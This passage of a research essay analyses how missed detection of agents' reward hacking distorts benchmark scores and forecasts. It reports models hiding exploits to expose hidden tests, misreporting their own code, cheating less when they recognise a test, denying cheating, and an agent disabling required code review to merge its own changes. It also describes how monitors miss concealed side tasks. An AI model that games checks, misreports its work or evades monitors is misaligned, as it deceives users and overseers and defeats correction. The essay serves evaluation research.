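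One of Jain's examples is a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine but couldn't, because the environment was newer than the developers' fix. From this failure, the agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Cursor then removed the project's history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. This comparison does not depend on the auditing agent's judgment, and Cursor published it even though its own model had the largest drop. It may slightly exaggerate the effect of copying, because the internet restrictions also cut agents off from ordinary documentation.

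The audit and the rerun together show that an agent often copies a fix it could have written, so a high rate of cheating need not mean that a model lacks the ability. If every retrieved fix counted as a failure, Opus 4.8's score would be 37% of 87.1%, or about 32%. In the sealed environment it scored 73%. If it still solved the tasks it had previously solved unaided, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had retrieved the fix.

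Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual also hint at an effect of run length. Opus 4.8's scores in the open and sealed environments differed by 4 to 5 points at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings and by 8 to 9 points at the two highest. Higher settings probably lead to longer runs on the same tasks, which may give an agent more opportunity to find a fix. But the benchmark has only 300 tasks, and the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point even at its highest setting.

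OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Retrieval may have contributed to the increase. In Jain's measurements, it added less than one point to Opus 4.6's score and 14 points to Opus 4.8's, although the differences were generally smaller for GPT models.

### Undetected cheating and measured ability

METR has to decide how to score a run with cheating before it can estimate a model's time horizon. It normally makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. METR's staff and automated tools flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before deciding on the final scores. The choice usually matters little, but it dominated the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the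 model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
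| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

None of the three figures fairly measures ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-bench Pro. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the runs left METR without data for several informative long tasks. It also raises the estimate if the model cheats mainly when honest work is failing, because it removes runs that would otherwise have failed. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

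All three methods apply only to the cheating that METR detected. An undetected successful cheat is counted as an honest success, which both lowers the measured cheating rate and raises the measured ability. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 32 hours. It solves 20 honestly, passes 40 by cheating and fails 40. The evaluator counts every detected cheat as a failure.

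METR fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task of length t, with the time horizon H as the length at which p is 50%. For simplicity, assume that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles:

p / (1 − p) = H / t

With perfect detection the success rate is 20%, so the odds are 0.25 and the time horizon is 0.25 × 32 = 8 hours. The table shows the same calculation for worse detectors.

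| Cheating detected | Measured cheating rate | Measured success rate | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 20% | 8 hours |
| Half | 20% | 40% | 21 hours |
| None | 0% | 60% | 48 hours |

The model is the same in every row, but a worse detector makes it appear more honest and more capable. A false alarm on an honest success raises the measured cheating rate and lowers the measured time horizon.

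A real estimate uses tasks of many lengths, so the effect of missed cheating depends on which tasks it occurs in. It barely changes the curve on short tasks, which the model nearly always solves anyway, but a few missed cheats can shift the curve a lot on the longest tasks, where honest success is rare. METR's tasks are already less reliable for measuring long time horizons, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

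In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Because people score this task, an agent cannot pass it by tampering with a scoring program, but it could still invent supporting results, which the scorer would have to notice.

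### When a new model seems honest

A low measured rate of cheating can also fail to hold up when the runs are read more closely. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model hardly ever cheated in most environments, and its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. After skimming the flagged runs, peralice thought the grader had made mistakes and the model was even more honest than its score suggested. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that materially affected what the solution did.

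Here a quick human review of flagged runs, meant to remove false alarms, nearly removed real cases. An evaluator who relied on that review alone would have published too low a rate of reward hacking. METR had warned of this problem in its account of o3, where recognising a hack sometimes required familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code.

peralice then added one line to the prompt of an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. If the result holds, an evaluation that the model recognises as a test of its honesty could record much less cheating than the same model would do elsewhere.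 A perfect detector would not correct this, because the missing cases never occur in the runs it reads.

Comparisons between models also depend on the test. The security company Gray Swan published a new reward-hacking test in December 2026, on which Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. If that makes 125 runs per model, 0.8% is a single run, and the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% could easily be chance, though the gap between these models and Gemini is too large for that.

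Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reading the transcript of its run. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. More recent models have been less forthcoming. The UK AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

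### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks reward agents for passing tests, and their designers know what a correct solution looks like, but users in ordinary coding sessions may never specify exactly what counts as success. Transluce studied 8,600 of these ordinary sessions in August 2026, some from its own staff's use of coding agents and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

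The study measured overselling, in which the agent overstates its success, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. Both overlap with reward hacking but are not the same as it. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test in a real project is using a method that agents also use to cheat on benchmarks.

Transluce wrote a detailed rubric for each behaviour with help from Claude Fable, and Claude Opus 5 used the rubrics to judge the transcripts. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, the project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge code into the main branch. The agent switched off this requirement, merged its own code, and switched the requirement back on. The merged code went live automatically. The agent had told the user only that it was merging.

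The table gives the share of sessions with each behaviour.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The severe rates of about 2% therefore apply only to SWE-chat and are not typical even of its users. By Transluce's count, one developer's sessions contained 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that developer had written explicit rules about code review. An agent can only evade checks that exist, so a user with stricter rules may record more violations from the same agent. Transluce also warns against comparing the models in its data, because developers used them for different work.

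The procedure for severe cases guarded mainly against false alarms. The rubrics required strong evidence for a severe verdict and told the judge to resolve doubts in the agent's favour. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each severe verdict, wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent, and decided whether to overturn it. This review could lower the severe rate but not raise it, because it did not cover sessions the judge had not marked severe. Transluce had refined the rubrics on 100 random sessions, but at a rate of 2% those would contain only about two severe cases, too few to estimate the share the judge missed.

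The amount of text also made some omissions hard to detect. An agent may announce that its work is ready to merge without having started the reviews it was supposed to run. A judge has to check the entire transcript to establish that the reviews never started, whereas a false statement can be visible in one place. Transluce found that larger models could sometimes do this kind of check, but chose not to measure behaviours such as laziness for similar reasons. Judges could therefore miss omissions more often as sessions grow longer.

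Transluce breaks its results down by model and by user, but not by session length. A breakdown by length would need careful reading, since longer sessions contain more chances to misbehave. SWE-chat sessions average about 59 tool calls, so the 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion corresponds to about one case per 3,100 calls. If the risk per call stayed the same and cases were independent, about 17% of sessions with 590 calls would contain a severe case. A measured rate of 10% in such sessions would therefore be well below what a constant risk predicts, despite being much higher than 1.9%. Agents could be behaving better in long sessions, or the judge could be missing more cases.

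To separate those explanations, people have to read sessions that the judge passed, as METR did with o3's runs on three families of tasks. Suppose the judge found only half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat. About 1.9% of the sessions it passed would contain a missed case, and a reviewer who read 100 of them would have a 14% chance of finding none. Reading 1,000 would turn up about 19 missed cases on average. With that result, the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 63%, even if the reviewer made no mistakes and every flagged case was real. Comparing short sessions with long ones at that precision would take about 1,000 readings in each group, and more in any group where missed cases are rarer.

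## What undercounting does to extrapolations

Researchers have to extrapolate from shorter tasks to estimate how often agents will cheat on week-long ones. Missed cheating always lowers the measured rates, but it distorts their growth with task length only if the share that detectors miss also changes with length.

### Constant and falling sensitivity

Without false alarms, the measured rate m is the true rate h multiplied by the detector's sensitivity s. The growth in the measured rate from a short task (1) to a long one (2) is therefore

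m₂ / m₁ = (h₂ / h₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

If sensitivity is constant, the last factor is 1. A detector that always catches half of the cheating measures true rates of 4%, 8% and 16% as 2%, 4% and 8%. The measured rates are too low, but they double at each step, just as the true rates do. An evaluator who knows that the detector catches half can extrapolate the measured rates and double the result.

False alarms distort the measured growth rate even when both error rates are constant. With 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, true rates of 4%, 8% and 16% appear as 8%, 11% and 17%. Growth looks much slower than it is because false alarms make up more than half of the lowest figure.

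When detectors become less sensitive as tasks get longer, they also hide growth in the rate of reward hacking. In this invented example, there are no false alarms and the true rate doubles each time task length quadruples.

| Task length | True rate | Sensitivity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 95% | 3.8% |
| 4 hours | 8% | 80% | 6.4% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 50% | 8.0% |

A straight line through the measured rates, with one step per fourfold increase in length, gives a rate of about 10% at 64 hours. If the true rate keeps doubling, it will be 32% at that length. Part of this gap comes from fitting a straight line to a rate that doubles, so the next table shows the 64-hour forecast from each kind of trend.

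| Trend | Fitted to true rates | Fitted to measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 21% | 10% |
| Constant proportional growth | 32% | 12% |

Choosing the right kind of curve barely improves the forecast from the measured rates, because most of the growth is missing from the data.

Measuring the rate at 64 hours might not expose the error. If sensitivity had fallen to 32% by then, the detector would flag about 10% of runs, as the straight line predicted, and miss more than two-thirds of the cheating. If sensitivity halved at every step while cheating doubled, the measured rate would stay flat.

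### The case that undercounting grows with length

A cheat can stay the same size while the run grows. Copying a known fix may take one command whether the task lasts an hour or a week. The padding experiments by Yang and colleagues show that judges can miss much more when the same evidence is surrounded by far more text.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a similar failure in ordinary runs. METR gave agents a secret side task to complete during their main task and had other models monitor the transcripts. In one run, GPT-4o failed to notice that the agent had solved a combinatorics puzzle halfway through a machine-learning exercise. Moderately capable monitors tended to make this kind of mistake on longer main tasks.

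To confirm this reading, researchers would need to test each detector separately and show that sensitivity falls in naturally long runs when the cheat stays the same. In *The Oversight Gap*, seven models looked for leaks of private data by comparing two runs. As the runs grew from 2 to 64 turns, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern. A forecast based on one of the other five models might need no adjustment for length.

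### The case that other errors cancel it

False alarms could rise with run length and offset the missed cheating. In the invented example, false-positive rates of 0.2%, 1.7% and 9.5% at the three lengths would bring the measured rates back to 4%, 8% and 16%. Larger increases would make cheating seem to grow faster than it does. An increase of this size is plausible because the judges Rahman and colleagues tested on ordinary mistakes raised far more false alarms on benchmarks with longer runs.

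This offset affects a judge's raw rates but not rates from which people have removed the false alarms. An evaluator can check for it by measuring the judge's false-positive rate on clean runs of each length.

Sensitivity could also rise with length, because longer cheating may leave more traces. If the sensitivities in the example ran in the opposite order, from 50% to 95%, the measured rates would be 2%, 6.4% and 15.2%. Fitting constant proportional growth to them would give 44% at 64 hours, well above the true 32%.

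Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They trained models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. This made the models better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, although the training contained no examples of evading a monitor. They then gave a version of Kimi K2.6 hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of multi-step agent tasks, and had GPT-5.5 read its reasoning.

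The study used the same score as Guan and colleagues, which combines sensitivity with the share of clean runs cleared. Among runs where the agent completed the side task, the score generally rose with the number of steps. It approached the maximum of 1 on longer runs when the agent wasn't told to hide the side task. Instructions to hide it lowered the score mainly on shorter runs. In one email task, the agent used a tool call to set up a secret deletion rule but wrote only about the main task in its reasoning.

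The number of steps was not randomly assigned, so tasks that took longer may also have required more explicit reasoning about the hidden goal. In separate tests of single answers, Yong and colleagues found that side tasks were harder to conceal when the model had to write out its reasoning to solve them.

These findings are compatible with the padding experiments because the length of a run and the length of the cheat can have opposite effects on detection. Padding adds text around a fixed action, which makes the action harder to find, while a cheat that takes many steps gives the monitor more to detect. In METR's study, the strongest monitors almost always caught the more obvious side tasks, which required more interaction with the environment. They tended to fail on runs that people would probably also find hard to judge, such as those where one subtle action completed the side task.

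A forecast therefore depends on how agents will cheat on long tasks. Rogero notes that several sources report more complex exploits with more steps, which should make them easier to detect. But copied fixes could stay as short as they are now.

### The case that better detectors outpace the problem

Detectors improve along with the models they are built from. When Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with newer judges, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking. If future judges caught 95% of cheating at every length, the measured rates in the example would be 3.8%, 7.6% and 15.2%, and extrapolating them would give about 30% at 64 hours, close to the true 32%.

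But Hall and Thompson used new judges on old agents' transcripts, and newer agents may be harder to catch. In METR's study, stronger monitors caught more side tasks and stronger agents hid them better. When monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, agents with long time horizons relative to the monitor's were more likely to escape detection. If that pattern holds and agents and monitors improve at the same rate, sensitivity will stay roughly the same.

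Reading the agent's reasoning may also become less helpful. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning has roughly doubled each year.

This reading requires each new generation of detectors to catch a larger share of the cheating by agents of the same generation, including on long tasks. Better detectors can also create a false trend. If the true rate stayed at 10% while sensitivity rose from 50% to 90%, the measured rate would rise from 5% to 9%. Evaluators can reduce this error by running the newest detector on stored transcripts from every generation of agents.

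### Longer tasks and newer models

Forecasts of how future models will behave on long tasks must account for both how one model's behavior changes as its tasks get longer and how behavior on the same tasks changes across model generations. Reward hacking could rise steeply with task length even while it falls from one generation to the next.

Findings across model generations are mixed. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's tests, except for GPT models, and in ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models. More capable models did better in SpecBench, although its measure counts poor engineering as well as cheating.

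AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear trend in cheating with capability on cybersecurity tasks. AISI used an LLM monitor to look for attempts to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, Constantin gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences between models from the same company could easily be due to chance.

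The averages for OpenAI (12.7%) and Anthropic (8.5%) are further apart, but differences in the monitor's sensitivity could explain this gap too. If the monitor caught 90% of attempts by the OpenAI models and 60% of those by the Anthropic models, the true rate would be about 14% for both. The evidence available to the monitor varied by model. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions classified as cheating.

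### METR's argument from visible misbehaviour

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found an unusually high rate of cheating. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this behaviour, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

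METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, extensively monitoring the model's use inside the company, and sharing incidents with METR. METR also says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

Visible cheating suggests that training has not yet taught a model to hide all its misbehaviour, because a model that had learned this would not cheat so openly. It is weaker evidence that monitors can catch dangerous behaviour. A monitor that reliably catches open cheating may still miss a model that is trying to hide a larger plan, just as judges' accuracy on obvious examples is little evidence of their accuracy on subtle ones.

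In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR's Rein (2026) observes that current models still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in logs. But an incident that leaves little evidence is less likely to be noticed. Because of this selection effect, the known cases would look easy to detect even if many others were not.

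### Whether any result could count against hidden cheating

METR argues only that a sharp fall in the measured rate of cheating would make evasion more of a concern. Treating a low rate as proof that models hide their cheating would make hidden cheating impossible to disprove, because a high rate would also be taken as proof that they cheat.

Finding almost no cheating can be good news overall even though it raises the estimated chance of hidden cheating. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 60% chance of cheating openly, a 30% chance of being honest and a 10% chance of cheating in ways the detector misses. If the detector then finds almost nothing, the evaluator can rule out open cheating. The other two possibilities keep their ratio of three to one, so the chance of honesty rises to 75% and the chance of hidden cheating to 25%.

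More results from the same detector cannot distinguish an honest model from a hidden cheater, because both produce low detected rates. The evaluator needs a test on which they would behave differently. Suppose a hidden cheater would open a planted answer file in 30% of runs, and a log records every access. If the model never opens the file in 20 runs, the chance that it is a hidden cheater falls from 25% to below 0.1%. But if there is a 50% chance that a hidden cheater would recognise the file as a test and always avoid it, the same result lowers the chance only to about 14%.

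Learned evasion would be less plausible if file logs and held-out tests showed the same fall in reward hacking as the judge did, especially in tasks that gave no hint of being a test. It would be more plausible if only the judge's rate fell. The claim that undercounting grows with length would be weaker if a detector caught the same share of known cheats at every length, or if human reviewers found no more missed cheating in long runs than in short ones. A flat measured rate would not be evidence against either claim.

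Claude Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on one benchmark at first led peralice to think that Anthropic might have solved straightforward reward hacking. On a Terminal Bench task with known flaws, however, the model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tuned its code to the evaluation data. peralice tentatively concludes that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that the drop in cheating was specific to one kind of test, though the evidence from outside that benchmark is a single task.

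OpenAI's results can't establish the sharp fall that METR had in mind, because they come from two tests that measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol had an exceptionally high rate in METR's June evaluation, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, in Gray Swan's December test. Faisal describes a Gray Swan case in which an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was using. That is careless or destructive, but it need not involve exploiting a scorer. To show a fall, both models would have to be run on the same test.

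### How to measure the effect of length

A sound measurement starts with runs in which the evaluator already knows whether the agent cheated. Planted exploits can make this known without relying on a judge. The evaluator would use the same model and exploit on short and long versions of a task, with a similar chance of honest success on each. The long version would add steps that depend on one another rather than unrelated text. Varying the length of the cheat separately from the length of the run would show which of the two affects detection.

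Each detector needs separate estimates of its sensitivity and false-positive rate for every length band, with clean runs of the same length for comparison. About 100 cheating runs per band are enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 50%, but distinguishing 80% from 70% takes roughly 300.

The step that triggered the flag also matters. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on coding agents that broke security rules. A detector with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the rule-breaking runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so its first alert came at or after the violation in fewer than 22% of those runs. Longer runs would give such a detector more innocent steps to flag, which could make it seem more sensitive.

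Planted exploits may not resemble the ways agents cheat unprompted, so people also need to read ordinary runs that the detector passed. The invented example shows how much this could reveal. The table gives the number of missed cheats per 1,000 unflagged runs at each measured rate (3.8%, 6.4% and 8%).

| Task length | Sensitivity falls from 95% to 50% | Sensitivity stays at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 |
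| 4 hours | 17 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 87 | 5 |

Reading 100 of the unflagged 16-hour runs would reveal about nine missed cheats if sensitivity had fallen to 50%, and probably none or one if it had stayed at 95%. Even this small an audit could rule out such a large drop, though estimating sensitivity precisely would require reading many more runs.

Human readers also make mistakes, and probably make more in long transcripts. The evaluator should give them a mix of flagged and unflagged runs, include some known cheats, and hide the detector's verdicts. If readers catch 35 of 50 known cheats in one length band, their sensitivity there is about 70%, and the evaluator can use that estimate to correct their other findings.

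Finally, the detector must have had no role, even an indirect one, in training the model. OpenAI warns that when developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations, they may favour models that misbehave only when they believe nobody is monitoring them. A developer who uses a detector to choose between versions of a model could create the same pressure, even if the detector is never part of the reward.

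The record also needs protection, because an agent could otherwise remove evidence before any detector or human reader saw it. Rein recommends treating agents' transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and the systems that record them as critical to security.

### Studies that cover part of this design

METR's study of hidden side tasks comes closest to testing whether detection gets harder as tasks get longer. METR knew which agents had a side task, used main tasks that would take a person from two minutes to several hours, and set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of clean runs. METR found no convincing relationship between the length of the main task or the side task and how easily agents escaped detection.

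This does not show that length has no effect. METR had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, most of them short, and few agents hid in sophisticated ways. It set a threshold for each pair of agent and monitor, not for each length. Even with 120 clean runs, about six determined where a threshold fell. METR also counted transcripts too long for the monitor to read as unsuspicious, which would make some older monitors appear to miss more on long runs for purely technical reasons.

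Yong and colleagues report results by number of steps, but they used hidden side tasks and a monitor that saw only the main task's prompt and the agent's reasoning. Felicia and colleagues provide pairs of clean and rule-breaking runs on the same task, but those runs average only about 13 steps, and language models wrote them from descriptions of real security incidents.

AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had found by hand in its cyber evaluations, to estimate how much the monitor missed. It still calls its published rates lower bounds. The test examples can include only cheating that people recognised, and AISI breaks its results down by model and type of cheating, not by trajectory length.

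None of these studies measures how detectors' sensitivity to unprompted reward hacking changes with run length. METR's method could be adapted to measure this by replacing the secret side tasks with planted shortcuts that agents take without being told to, and by setting a separate threshold for each run length. Outside evaluators could run this test on any model they can access, but they would need the developer to disclose which detectors had influenced training. METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
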